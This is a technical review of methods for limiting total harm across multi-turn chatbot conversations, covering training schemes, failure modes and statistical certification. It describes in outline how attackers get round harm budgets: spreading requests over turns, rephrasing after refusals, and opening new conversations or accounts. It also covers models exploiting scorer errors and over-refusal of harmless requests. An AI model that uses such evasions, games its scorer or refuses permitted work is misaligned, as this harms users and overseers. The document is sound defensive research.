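MTSA, published by Guo and colleagues in 2025, starts from a turn at which a model complied with a harmful request, substitutes a safe reply and continues the conversation from there. It then trains the model with a form of DPO on the difference in future reward. Its labels are therefore closer to Q than ordinary turn-by-turn labels. MUSE-D, the defensive half of a 2025 project by Yan and colleagues, runs DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe replies at individual turns, chosen with a set of rules about risk.

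In the ShallowDefend method, the model writes a brief assessment of the user's intent at each turn, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards only the final turn. In one version, a simple rule checks whether the final decision matches the conversation's known type, either an attempt to obtain something harmful or an ordinary chat. In the other, a classifier judges the final reply, and the model may also redirect the user to something safe.

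The table shows the average share of safe outcomes on five collections of harmful conversations, and how often each model refused harmless requests on XSTest, a test for excessive caution.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: safe | Llama-3.1-8B: refused harmless requests | Qwen3-8B: safe | Qwen3-8B: refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 10.0% | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 10.4% | 80.2% | 26.0% |
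| MTSA | 69.2% | 10.8% | 84.8% | 38.4% |
| MUSE-D | 67.2% | 8.4% | 85.7% | 20.4% |
| ShallowDefend, rule | 90.4% | 20.4% | 93.4% | 26.4% |
| ShallowDefend, classifier | 92.9% | 21.6% | 87.6% | 16.8% |

MTSA's future rewards gave no advantage over plain DPO on Llama. On Qwen, they made the model safer, but it also refused many more harmless requests. Ma and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and had to change each one's settings for Qwen, so the methods' own developers might have obtained better results.

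All these methods lower harm, but none enforces a limit on it. Even the ShallowDefend models gave unsafe replies in 25–42% of the conversations based on human-written attacks. The test conversations also followed fixed scripts, so the attackers couldn't adapt to the model's replies.

Ma and colleagues reward only the final turn because the harmful request usually comes at the end, after innocuous turns. When they spread the reward over all turns, the model became less safe and complied more often, because easy early turns dominated the training signal. Their reward suits attacks of this form but not a limit on total harm, because a conversation in which the model reveals something dangerous at turn 3 and refuses at the last turn would get the full reward.

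They also found that a length budget for a whole conversation can have side effects. When the model had a fixed number of tokens for all its replies, it learned to write long answers to the easy early turns until the budget ran out, so the difficult later turns got a truncated reply or none. A separate cap on each reply solved the problem. A harm budget could fail in a similar way if training conversations ended when the budget ran out, because the model could use it up early to avoid the harder turns.

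## When per-turn rules lose the guarantee

If no reply's harm score exceeds the remaining budget, the conversation's total stays within the limit d. The proof needs accurate scores that are never negative. It also needs a cap that changes with the conversation, a complete record of earlier harm, a reply that fits the budget at every turn, and a model that follows the rule. Any of these can fail, sometimes without the developer noticing.

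### Caps fixed in advance

A per-turn cap that stays the same in every conversation can't replace the remaining budget. Suppose a conversation has two turns and the limit on total harm is 1. Harm scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both meet the limit, so allowing both requires a cap of at least 1 on each turn. But those caps also allow (1, 1), for a total of 2.

Caps that add up to d keep the total within d, but they forbid many acceptable conversations. In the fasting example, the limit is 0.5 and there are four turns, so an equal split gives each reply a cap of 0.125. The third reply scores 0.2 and breaks this cap, although the total so far is only 0.4. Caps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 would allow the reply, but they would forbid it if the user had asked for the fasting plan in the first turn.

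The loss grows quickly with the number of turns. Of all the combinations of scores with a total of at most d, equal caps allow a share of T!/T^T. This is half for two turns, 9.4% for four, and about two in a hundred million for twenty. (Most real replies score zero, so equal caps would reject a much smaller share of real conversations.)

Recomputing the cap from the remaining budget before every reply fixes this. The survey by Wachi and colleagues defines a varying cap as one number for each time step, but its lemma about limits on every conversation sets the cap equal to the remaining budget, which differs between conversations. The two-turn example would contradict the lemma if the cap were one number per step, but the lemma is correct if the cap can depend on what has happened so far.

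### Limits on the average

Another lemma in the survey concerns the mean total. For harm scores that are zero or more,

E[c_1 + … + c_T] ≤ d exactly when E[c_t] ≤ E[z_t] for every turn t

The condition for turn t is that the average running total through turn t is at most d. This average never falls, so the last turn's condition implies all the others, and the equivalence is correct.

E[z_t] is the mean remaining budget under a particular policy, so a different policy has different thresholds. With d = 1 again, a policy that always scores (1, 0) meets the limit and has mean remaining budgets of 1 and 0. A policy that always scores (0, 1) also meets the limit, but its mean remaining budgets are 1 and 1. Fixed thresholds that accept both policies also accept one that always scores (1, 1), whose mean total is twice the limit.

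Wachi and colleagues conclude from the lemma that limiting the mean total harm is a special case of limiting the mean harm at each turn. This doesn't follow under their own definitions, because they define each per-turn limit as a fixed number and treat one problem as a special case of another only if both allow the same policies.

This could cause an error in training if a developer measures the current model's mean remaining budgets and uses them as thresholds for the next model. If the current model always scores (0, 1), both thresholds are 1, so the next model can score (1, 1) and still meet both.

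Like any limit on the mean, the condition doesn't protect single conversations, but a developer can still use the lemma to examine a finished policy. This involves generating conversations, averaging the harm scores at each turn and finding the turn at which the running total of the averages passes d. If the averages are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 and the limit is 0.5, the total passes the limit at the third turn. Fixed limits on each turn's mean that add up to d are also still a safe substitute, but they are stricter than necessary, just as fixed caps are. For training, putting one multiplier on the total is simpler.

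### When part of the history is missing

A long conversation may not fit into the model's context window, so the system drops the oldest turns. Suppose it calculates the remaining budget from the visible text, which contains only the previous two turns. Before the fourth reply in the fasting example, it counts 0.1 and 0.2 and calculates that 0.2 remains, when only 0.1 does. A reply scoring 0.2 passes, and the total reaches 0.6.

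If the system sees only the previous w turns, the rule limits the total harm of any w + 1 consecutive turns, but not of the whole conversation. For example, if the limit is d and the system sees nine earlier turns, the total harm of a 100-turn conversation can reach 10d. Adding a summary of the dropped turns doesn't fix this unless the summary includes the amount of harm in them.

The developer can fix the arithmetic by storing the remaining budget as a number outside the text and subtracting each new score from it. The scores can still be wrong, because the scorer can't detect that a new fragment completes a dangerous procedure if the earlier fragments are missing from its input. The scorer therefore needs a longer window than the model, or a stored list of what the model has already output.

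*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* describes an experiment in which simulated users move through five stages of attachment to a chatbot, from practical use to replacing human relationships. The system has to infer the stage from their messages. In one test it misjudged the stage on 65.5% of turns when it used only the latest message, and on 44.1% when it used the whole history. The history helps considerably, but the estimates are still poor, and a stored number avoids the need for them.

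Users can also erase the history by starting a new conversation. With a limit of 0.5 per conversation, five conversations can do 2.5 units of harm. A user can paste the old replies into the first message and continue with a full budget.

To prevent this, the developer can attach the budget to the user's account. But if the budget never refills, a regular user eventually uses it up. At 0.01 per conversation, a budget of 0.5 lasts for 50 conversations. A monthly refill avoids this, but it limits the harm per month instead of the total. That may be reasonable for slightly poor advice, but not for a dangerous procedure, since a patient user can collect one fragment a month. An account budget also requires the developer to keep a harm record for each user, and it doesn't stop people who open several accounts.

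### When no reply fits the budget

A reply can obey the rule and still make a later breach unavoidable. Suppose the limit d is 0.5 and the first reply scores 0.45 for harm, which leaves 0.05. Half of all users then describe a crisis in which even the best available reply scores 0.1, so total harm exceeds the limit in half of all conversations. The second reply breaks the rule, but the model could have prevented the breach only by giving a lower-scoring first reply.

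The model therefore needs a reserve, as it does when refusals score above zero. Let m(h_t) be the smallest budget with which the model can finish the conversation from history h_t, whatever the user writes. After the last turn it is zero, and before that

m(h_t) = min over replies of { c_t + max over user messages of m(h_(t+1)) }

A reply is allowed if its score plus the largest reserve that might be needed after it is at most z_t. In the example, the reserve is 0.1, so the first reply may score at most 0.4. If the reserve needed at the start of the conversation exceeds d, no policy can stay within the limit in every conversation. The developer then has to raise d, correct the scorer or arrange for a person to take over.

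Nobody can calculate m over every possible user message, so a real system has to predict what users are likely to do. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, from September 2026, compares a planner that does this with a filter that looks one turn ahead. Both choose among five kinds of reply, from encouraging the user's attachment to redirecting them to other people. Kinds of reply that encourage attachment more are assigned higher helpfulness. Harm means the user reaches the last of the five stages.

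The filter estimates the current stage from the history, then picks the most helpful kind of reply whose estimated chance of harm at the next turn is below a threshold. The planner searches sequences of up to seven replies. It keeps a sequence only if, under each of three models of the user, the chance of harm over the next eight turns is at most a set tolerance, here 5%. It then favours the first reply that leaves open the largest number of safe and useful sequences.

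A third method, the myopic shield, also requires that at least one safe sequence remain, but picks the most helpful reply that meets this requirement. The researchers ran each method on 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns, first with effective protective replies and then with a weaker version of the most protective one.

| Method | Harm, effective protection | Helpfulness | Harm, weaker protection | Helpfulness |
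|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, seven replies ahead | 0.17% | 0.624 | 0.17% | 0.619 |
| One-turn filter with memory | 0.50% | 0.619 | 9.00% | 0.616 |
| Myopic shield | 6.33% | 0.674 | 7.83% | 0.592 |

With effective protection, the planner and the filter differ by only two conversations out of 600, which could easily be chance. When protection is weaker, the filter allows harm in 54 conversations and the planner in one, because a single protective reply can no longer undo the escalation. A method that waits until harm is one turn away therefore acts too late.

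The shield's results show that checking for a safe way forward isn't enough. The shield always chooses the most helpful permissible reply, which keeps it close to the limit of what is safe. In a test with sequences of two replies, it had no permissible reply on 20.7% of turns, compared with 5.1% for the planner.

The simulation favours the planner because the simulated users follow the same kind of model that the planner uses to predict them. The 5% tolerance also covers only the next eight turns and resets every turn, so it does not bound the risk over 30 turns. A developer who wants such a bound would have to subtract the risk already taken from a fixed total, as with a harm budget.

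### Finite penalties and prices that depend on the history

The small risk that any finite penalty leaves at each turn adds up over a conversation. Suppose the reference model would exceed the budget on 5% of turns, and those replies earn no more reward than others. With a penalty n and a KL weight β, the best policy multiplies the odds of exceeding the budget by e^(−n/β). For n/β = 5, the odds fall from 0.05/0.95 to 0.00035, so about 0.035% of turns still exceed it. At that rate, about 0.7% of 20-turn conversations and 3.5% of 100-turn conversations include at least one such turn.

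If the harmful replies earned 3β more reward than others, 0.7% of turns and 13% of 20-turn conversations would contain a breach. In theory, each time the penalty rises by 2.3β, the breach rate per turn falls about tenfold. But very large penalties disturb training, so the developer still needs to check replies before sending them.

Learning the penalty, as the Lagrangian method does with λ, can't enforce a rule for each turn if all histories share one λ. Suppose two conversations each have 0.2 of their budget left. Each unit of harm adds 2 points of reward in the first and 6 in the second. At λ = 4, the model does no harm in the first conversation and as much as it can in the second. At λ = 7, it does no harm in either, although both have budget left. The first conversation needs λ = 2 and the second needs λ = 6.

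Researchers have therefore replaced the single multiplier with a network that outputs a multiplier for each state. Such networks tend to make training oscillate, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. The multipliers lag behind changes in the policy, as a single λ does. The network also generalises, so an excessive multiplier in a dangerous state raises the multipliers of similar but safe states. And once the policy avoids a dangerous state, that state disappears from the training data and the network may lose the multiplier it learned for it.

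Their method adds a penalty on the square of the violation. In the second conversation above, a price of 6 makes all amounts of harm equally attractive. The squared term makes 0.2 the best amount, because any excess now costs more than it earns. The method also calculates a target price for each state and fits the network to these targets by ordinary regression:

target price = max(λ(h) + ρ · F(h), 0)

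Here ρ is the weight of the squared penalty, and F(h) is positive if the current policy would violate the safety rule from state h onward. With a multiplier of 1, ρ = 10 and F(h) = 0.2, the target is 3.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalty weights converge under standard assumptions and that the resulting policy is safe and optimal. They also report better safety and higher rewards than competing methods. But their theory assumes the policy always takes the same action in a given state and the action determines the next state. A chatbot samples its replies, and users can answer the same reply in different ways. For a conversation, the network would need the history and remaining budget as input.

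### Users unlike the simulator

A check on each reply works with any user, because it depends only on the reply's score and the remaining budget. What the model learned in training is less dependable, because real users may behave differently from simulated ones. Suppose simulated users give up after one refusal, while some real users rephrase their request and try up to ten times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a reply over the budget, the budget is exceeded in 1% of simulated conversations and 9.6% of conversations with these real users.

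If no conversation is more than K times as probable with real users as with the simulator, the real breach rate is at most K times the simulated rate. With K = 20, a simulated rate of 0.1% means a real rate of at most 2%. If some real conversations never occur in simulation, no such K exists, so this gives no bound.

The developer can train with several different simulators and require the model to stay within the limit with each of them. The planner in the attachment experiment uses a version of this idea, with three user models that differ in how they interpret the user's messages. Their parameters vary by up to 25% around an assumed profile of how susceptible the user is and how quickly they recover. A user who is twice as susceptible as the profile assumes falls outside that range. More simulators widen the range, but people who want to misuse a model will look for whatever the simulators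 left out.

### Why a preference loss on single replies gives no bound

Companies have far more single prompts with labelled replies than labelled conversations, so training on single prompts is more convenient. However, a low loss in this training does not ensure that harm stays limited over many turns. Li and colleagues prove this by comparing two policies.

A preference loss such as DPO's depends only on the probabilities that a policy gives to the stored replies to a finite set of prompts. Two policies that behave identically on those prompts therefore have the same loss, even if one replies safely to every other history and the other replies unsafely. An attacker can keep the conversation outside the training prompts by opening with a message longer than any of them, since every history from then on contains that message. Over T turns, the first policy then gives no unsafe replies and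 the second gives T.

Real networks generalise from their training prompts, so such an extreme contrast is unlikely in practice. The proof shows that any guarantee depends on an assumption about how the network generalises. The proof applies to both DPO and TRACE, the researchers' own training method.

The loss can also be low while a danger remains within a training example. Suppose a rejected reply has two tokens, where the first begins to comply and the second is harmful. The reference model writes the first token half the time. After training, the model writes it 1% of the time, but the harmful token still follows it as often as before. With β = 1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to at most 0.02, which looks like success. But a user who gets the model to write the first token faces the same risk of the harmful one as before training.

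### A bound that needs further conditions

Li and colleagues then ask what else has to hold for single-turn training to lower the risk in a conversation. At each position in a reply, let Q be the probability that the next token is unsafe. The bound uses five quantities:

- The base risk B is the sum of the old model's Q over all the positions that conversations with the new model pass through, averaged over those conversations.
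- Coverage ρ (not the penalty weight above) is the share of B at positions that have a counterpart in the training data, with the same harmful intent and a successful reduction in Q.
- Suppression Δ measures that reduction. Training has multiplied Q at each counterpart by e^(−Δ) or less.
- Transfer slack ε allows for differences between a position in a conversation and its counterpart. The new model's Q may be up to e^ε times higher in the conversation, and the old model's up to e^ε times lower.
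- Leakage L is the total increase in Q at positions without coverage.

At a covered position, the two allowances for slack and the suppression combine, so the new Q is at most e^(2ε−Δ) times the old Q. At the other positions, the new Q is at most the old one plus the leakage. Every unsafe reply must contain at least one unsafe token, so adding up all positions gives a bound on R, the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation:

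R ≤ [1 − ρ · (1 − e^(2ε−Δ))] · B + L

The researchers did not estimate these quantities for any model, so the numbers below are invented. The base risk is 0.8 throughout.

| Coverage ρ | Suppression Δ | Slack ε | Leakage L | Bound on unsafe replies per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 70% | unlimited | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
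| 70% | 3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Even perfect suppression can't lower the bound below 0.29, because it has no effect on the 30% of the risk that isn't covered. With a slack of 1.5, the two allowances cancel the suppression completely. In the last row, the new risks outweigh the reduction.

B is the old model's risk in the new model's conversations rather than its own, so a bound below B can still allow more unsafe replies per conversation than the old model gave. Suppose the old model refused curtly, so that users soon left, and it gave 0.2 unsafe replies per conversation. The new model keeps users talking for 20 turns, and the old model's risk at those histories would add up to 0.8. A bound of 0.37 is then less than half of B, but it still permits an increase from 0.2.

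B can also be too large to be useful. If 20 replies each have 200 positions with a 1% risk at each position, B is 40, although a conversation of 20 turns can't contain more than 20 unsafe replies. The bound also counts unsafe replies without measuring how harmful each one is. If safe replies score zero and unsafe ones at most c_max, the mean total is at most c_max · R. This limits only the mean, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on the total in every conversation.

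### How TRACE trains and what it achieved

The training data for TRACE are 400 harmful requests, each with a safe reply and a rejected one. For the safe replies, the method gives more weight to the tokens that lead to a refusal. It compares the reference model with a copy from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse. The log ratio of the two models' probabilities gives each token a contrast r_j, and the method adds up the contrasts from that token onward with a discount of one half:

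G_j = r_j + 0.5 · G_(j+1)

If "I" has a contrast of 0.6 and the next token, "cannot", has 1.0, their sums are 1.1 and 1.0. "I" gets the greater weight because it begins the refusal.

In the rejected reply, TRACE selects up to ten positions where the token's probability has risen most relative to the reference model. At each one, its loss targets both that token and the likeliest alternatives, because making one harmful word less likely may lead the model to another. This set of tokens may miss some unsafe ones. If it contains 90% of the unsafe probability and training cuts each unsafe token in it to 5% of its old probability, then Q falls to 14.5% of its old value, and Δ is 1.9 instead of the 3 that full coverage would give. TRACE also penalizes the size of the training gradient to discourage large changes to the model's other abilities.

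Li and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 27 billion parameters against seven kinds of multi-turn attack. An attack succeeded if a judge found that any reply in the conversation had helped with the harmful goal. The table shows success rates averaged over the seven attacks.

| Model | Before training | Best competing method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3% | 53.1% | 26.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 58.9% | 27.1% |
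| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | unclear | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1% | 54.7% | 34.4% |

For every model and every attack, TRACE had the lowest attack success rate, averaging 29.0%, compared with 51.9% for the best competing method on each model. All seven competing methods made Qwen-3.6-27B more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks than it was before training. They used the same 400 single-turn examples, so this is direct evidence that training on single-turn examples can fail over several turns.

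The comparison needs checking, however, because some published figures look like copying errors. The seven results for the untrained Qwen-3.5-27B are identical to those for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, so the table leaves them out. For W-DOOR, one of the strongest competitors, six of the seven results on Qwen-3.6-27B match those on Llama to two decimal places. Three other competitors each have the same result on Gemma as on Qwen-3.5-9B for one attack.

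The method is also sensitive to its settings. On Llama, weighting each token by its own contrast alone raised the attack success rate from 27.1% to 43.6%, and selecting 20 positions instead of 10 raised it to 46.6%. The researchers chose the settings on Llama using the same attacks they report, so the Llama results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is.

TRACE lowered scores on two tests of general ability by at most 1.23 percentage points, but Llama refused 17.2% of harmless requests, up from 5.5%. With a gentler setting, it refused 12.2% of them, and attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time. The most persistent attack, which used about 70 turns per goal, still succeeded in 54% of cases on average across the five models.

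Given these results, single-turn training is a useful start because its effects can carry over to conversations, but it does not enforce a limit on a conversation's total harm.

### Which failures also affect the Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method with a limit on the mean total avoids some of these problems because it sets no cap on single turns, but it still has the others.

| Problem | Does it affect the Lagrangian method? |
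|---|---|
| Caps fixed in advance | No. The penalty applies to the total, however the harm falls across turns. |
| A limit on the average | No. The method targets the mean total directly, although single conversations can exceed d. |
| Truncated or summarised history | Partly. The model needs no running budget in use, but the scorer needs the history during training. |
| A new conversation that resets the budget | Yes. Five conversations can do five times the harm of one. |
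| No reply within the budget | Only if unavoidable harm is so common that no policy has a mean total below d. |
| A finite penalty | No, if training converges, because λ rises for as long as the mean exceeds d. |
| Users unlike the simulator | Yes, and more easily. The mean can rise merely because a known kind of user becomes more common. |
| Training on single turns only | Yes. The multiplier then limits the harm of single replies, not the total. |

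## Checking that the trained model keeps the limit

Training does not guarantee that the model keeps the total harm of a conversation within the limit d when it talks to real users. The developer therefore has to measure this total in new conversations, using a test that a model over the limit would probably fail. The test needs users and a scorer that played no part in training, and enough conversations to reveal rare harm.

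### Users the model has not met

A simulated user that has a goal and reads each reply before answering can rephrase a refused request or accept an offer of more detail. A scripted user can't do this because its messages don't depend on the model's replies.

Guo and colleagues tested models this way in their study of harm amplification. Qwen3-14B played the simulated users in the tests, while a smaller model played them in training. They had fine-tuned the smaller model to play users because a safety-trained model may refuse to go on playing a malicious one. If the simulator refuses during a test, the chatbot looks safe only because the user stopped trying to get harmful responses, so the developer should read some transcripts to check that the simulated users pursued their goals. The goals should also be new, because a different simulator that pursues the training goals tests much less.

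The test also needs long, ordinary conversations, because small scoring errors can add up and exhaust the budget, and the model may then refuse reasonable requests. A ten-turn test could miss this. To check for it, the developer can make the same harmless request at turn 1 of some conversations and turn 30 of others, then compare the refusal rates. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% probability takes about 435 conversations of each kind.

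### A second scorer, checked by people

Training favours replies whose harm the scorer underestimates, so testing with the same scorer would probably miss that harm. Guo and colleagues trained with one classifier and tested with another, WildGuard.

A new scorer can also make large errors. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used four automatic judges to assess attacks on a small DeepSeek model. Llama Guard rated 83.3% of the attacks as successful, Qwen3Guard 73.5%, gpt-oss-safeguard 43.9% and GPT-4o-mini 26.6%. In a sample that people also labelled, GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels on 91% of GPT-4.1-mini's replies but on only 13% of the DeepSeek model's. It raised no false alarms on the DeepSeek sample, so every mismatch was a harmful reply it had labelled safe, and it caught at most 13% of the harmful replies. A developer therefore has to compare the scorer's labels with human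 labels on replies from the model under test.

A test's result is weaker if the scorer misses harm. If the breach rate based on the scorer's flags is at most 1%, but the scorer catches only 80% of breaches, the true rate may be as high as 1.25%. If it catches only 13%, the true rate may be almost 8%. People should read every conversation that the scorer flags and a random sample of those it passes. For a limit on the mean, they should also grade how much harm each conversation contains, since a scorer can get every yes-or-no verdict right and still underestimate the totals.

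### How many conversations are enough

If a model exceeds the limit in a share p of conversations, the probability of seeing no breach in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 299, this is just under 5%. A test with no breach in 299 conversations therefore supports a breach rate under 1% at 95% confidence. A test with one breach needs more conversations to support the same claim.

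| Breach rate to rule out | Conversations needed if none breaks the limit | If one does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A model with an acceptable breach rate can still fail such a test. A model with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 conversations without a breach, and one with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance.

When there are more breaches, the developer can compute a Clopper-Pearson interval, the range of rates that the result does not rule out. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from this standard method. For 20 breaches in 1,000 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 3.1%. This shows that the model breaks a 1% limit and keeps a 5% limit, but not whether it keeps a 2% limit. If the limit must hold in every conversation, one confirmed breach shows that the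 model breaks it, and no number of conversations without a breach can prove that the model keeps it.

If harm is very rare, ordinary sampling usually finds none, and the lower end of the interval is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* raises the lower end by steering the model towards harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues use a related method, importance sampling, in which they sample from an altered model that produces harm more often and weight each result by the real model's probability of producing it divided by the altered model's. They tested single replies but also describe a version for conversations, which needs a model of how users respond. A conversation's weight is the product of the ratios for all its replies, so if the altered model is twice as likely as the real model to write each of ten replies, the conversation gets a weight of only 1/1,024.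 A few conversations with unusually large weights can then dominate the estimate.

All these calculations assume that the conversations are independent. Suppose a developer runs 30 conversations for each of ten goals, and whether the model breaks the limit depends only on the goal. The 300 conversations are then no more informative than ten, and finding no breach rules out only rates above 26%. Ma and colleagues allow for this when they average over their collections of harmful conversations. They use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test results, and they resample whole groups of conversations about the same behaviour instead of single conversations. Their best Qwen3-8B model beat MUSE-D, the strongest competing method, by nearly nine times the half-width of its 95% interval. These intervals account for chance differences between test conversations, but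 not between training runs.

Testing whole conversations directly measures how often they breach the limit, while combining single-turn results gives a guarantee that weakens with each turn. If a developer knows only that each reply is safe with probability at least p, whatever came before, they can guarantee a safe k-turn conversation only with probability p^k. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* groups the states of a conversation, bounds the moves between groups, and reports a guarantee about twice as high.

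### Why a limit on the mean is harder to certify

Suppose 0.05% of conversations have a total harm of 1,000 and the rest have 0. The mean is 0.5, above a limit of 0.2, but a test of 1,000 conversations has a 61% chance of including no harmful ones. A measured mean is therefore weak evidence of the true mean unless the developer knows how large a conversation's total can get.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only that maximum. If totals lie between 0 and b, then with 95% confidence

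true mean ≤ measured mean + b · √(log(20)/(2n))

For b = 10 and n = 1,000, the margin is 0.39. This is larger than a limit of 0.2, so the model could not pass even if every test conversation were harmless. If the measured mean were 0.1, the developer would need about 15,000 conversations to lower the bound to 0.2.

A sharper form of the inequality takes into account that totals vary little when their mean is close to zero. Divide the measured mean by b to get x. The bound is then b times the largest m for which

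n · [x · log(x/m) + (1 − x) · log((1 − x)/(1 − m))] ≤ log(20)

The bracket is the KL divergence between two weighted coins. The results for 1,000 conversations are:

| Largest possible total | Measured mean | Hoeffding's simple bound | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.198 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.87 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 3.97 | 0.57 |

With the sharper bound, 1,000 conversations are just enough in the second row. But if a total can reach 100, 1,000 conversations aren't enough to certify a limit of 0.2, even if all of them are harmless. This matters for long conversations because the largest possible total grows with the number of turns. A check that stops replies over the budget also helps here. If it keeps every total at or below 1, the simple margin falls to 0.04.

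The mean depends on how common each kind of user is, so the result holds only for the mix of users in the test. A developer who tests each group separately can calculate how far the mix can shift before the model exceeds the limit. For example, if the mean total harm is 5 for hostile users and 0.05 for everyone else, the model stays within a limit of 0.2 as long as fewer than 3% of users are hostile. This calculation does not cover kinds of users who were not in the test.

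### High-confidence RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* builds a final test into training. Its method, HC-RLHF, works on single replies and limits their mean cost to a threshold τ:

1. Split the prompts into two parts, one for training and one for a safety test.
2. Train a model on the first part under a limit that is stricter than the real one: mean cost + K · (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ. A learned λ enforces it in the usual way.
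3. Let the finished model answer the prompts in the second part. Score its m replies with the cost model and compute an upper bound on the true mean cost, which is the measured mean + t · (standard deviation)/√m. Here t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on the chosen confidence.
4. Release the model if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise, return "no solution found", and leave the developer to decide what to do, for example to go back to the base model.

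The stricter limit in step 2 makes the model more likely to pass. Training checks the cost on the same data again and again, so the model can come to look safer there than it is. K depends on the training batch size B and the size n of the test set:

K = 4 · t/√B + 2 · t/√n

With a batch of 128, a test set of 4,000 and 90% confidence, K is about 0.5. If the harm scores have a standard deviation of 4, the training target has to be about 2 points below τ.

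The probability that the procedure releases a model whose true mean cost exceeds τ is at most δ, which the researchers set at 10%. This guarantee holds regardless of how well training went, because training never uses the test prompts. Step 4 of the printed algorithm compares the bound on the cost with zero, which is correct only when τ = 0. For any other threshold, the developer has to subtract τ first, as the paper's definition of the safety condition does.

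In the main check of the guarantee, the researchers ran the procedure 30 times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,000 training prompts, and none of the models was unsafe. If the runs were independent, this would rule out failure rates above 9.5%, just below the 10% that the guarantee allows. But each run used a resample of the same data, so the evidence is weaker. Every model also passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

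In another experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model once for each of five thresholds. Safe RLHF met the thresholds of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. An automatic judge also compared the two methods' replies to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's reply less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, and it rated HC-RLHF's more helpful in 55 and Safe RLHF's in 30.

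The weak point is that the same cost model is used in both training and the safety test, so a language model that has learned to exploit the cost model's errors would pass. The researchers also fitted the cost model to comparisons alone, without the safe/unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses. Comparisons do not fix a zero point, so a mean cost below 0 does not by itself show that the replies are safe on average.

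To apply the procedure to conversations, the developer would have to split the data by users' goals, so that no goal appears on both sides. Each data point would be the total C of one conversation between the finished model and a held-out simulated user, measured by a scorer that was not used in training. If the product includes a check on replies, that check should be on during the test.

The bound in step 3 also needs replacing, because it assumes that sample means are roughly normally distributed. Suppose 2.1% of conversations have a total harm of 10 and the rest have none, so the mean is 0.21, just above the limit of 0.2. In 12% of samples of 100 conversations, there is no harm. The standard deviation and the upper bound are then both zero and the model passes, although a test at 95% confidence should pass an unsafe model at most 5% of the time. The paper offers Hoeffding's inequality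 as an alternative, but the sharper form above would work better. If the limit is on the chance of a breach, the developer can count breaches instead.

A developer whose model fails will probably retrain it and test it again. Each attempt needs new test conversations, because the results on the old ones have influenced the retraining. Even with new conversations, if five unsafe models are each tested at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 23%. Testing each at 99% confidence keeps that chance below 5%.

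### What to report

Two policies with the same mean total harm, like policies A and B earlier, can differ greatly in their worst conversations. A developer should therefore report the distribution of totals: the share of conversations with no harm, the 95th and 99th percentiles, the mean of the worst 5% and the largest total. The developer should also report the share of conversations over the limit, with its confidence interval and the number of independent goals or users it is based on.

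Measuring harm at each turn shows whether the model gets worse as a conversation goes on. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports mean scores for each turn across 116 20-turn conversations. Models deliberately steered towards harmful behaviour had significantly lower safety scores from the third turn on, while the ordinary model's scores stayed high. The paper corrects for the number of comparisons, which is necessary because 20 separate tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average.

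Real conversations end at different times, so a plot of harm by turn should also show how many conversations reach each turn. If 1,000 conversations start, 50 reach turn 40, and three of those get a harmful reply there, the rate at that turn is 6% of the conversations still running but 0.3% of the 1,000 that started.

The same curve should include refusals of harmless requests. If the system replaces replies that go over the budget with a fixed message, the developer should report how often this happens at each turn, because a long conversation full of these messages stays within the limit but is useless to the user.

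### What existing multi-turn tests measure

Guo and colleagues prepared 432 malicious and 446 harmless scenarios for their benchmark, HarmAmp. Each malicious scenario has a plan of about four steps. In 63.7% of the malicious scenarios, the user lacks the knowledge to reach the goal alone. In the others, the user wants help turning information about a target into something usable, or repeating a harmful activity on a larger scale. The final test used 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios.

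The study's harm score, which rose sharply from single requests to conversations, is the share of malicious scenarios in which the model produced a harmful completion. It doesn't measure how harm changes from turn to turn or how much harm each conversation did. The score can also rise a lot just because a conversation gives the user more chances. In the MultiBreak tests on the small DeepSeek model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 26.6% of attacks succeeded on the first try and 77.9% within ten tries. A fairer comparison would repeat the single request as many times as the conversation has turns.

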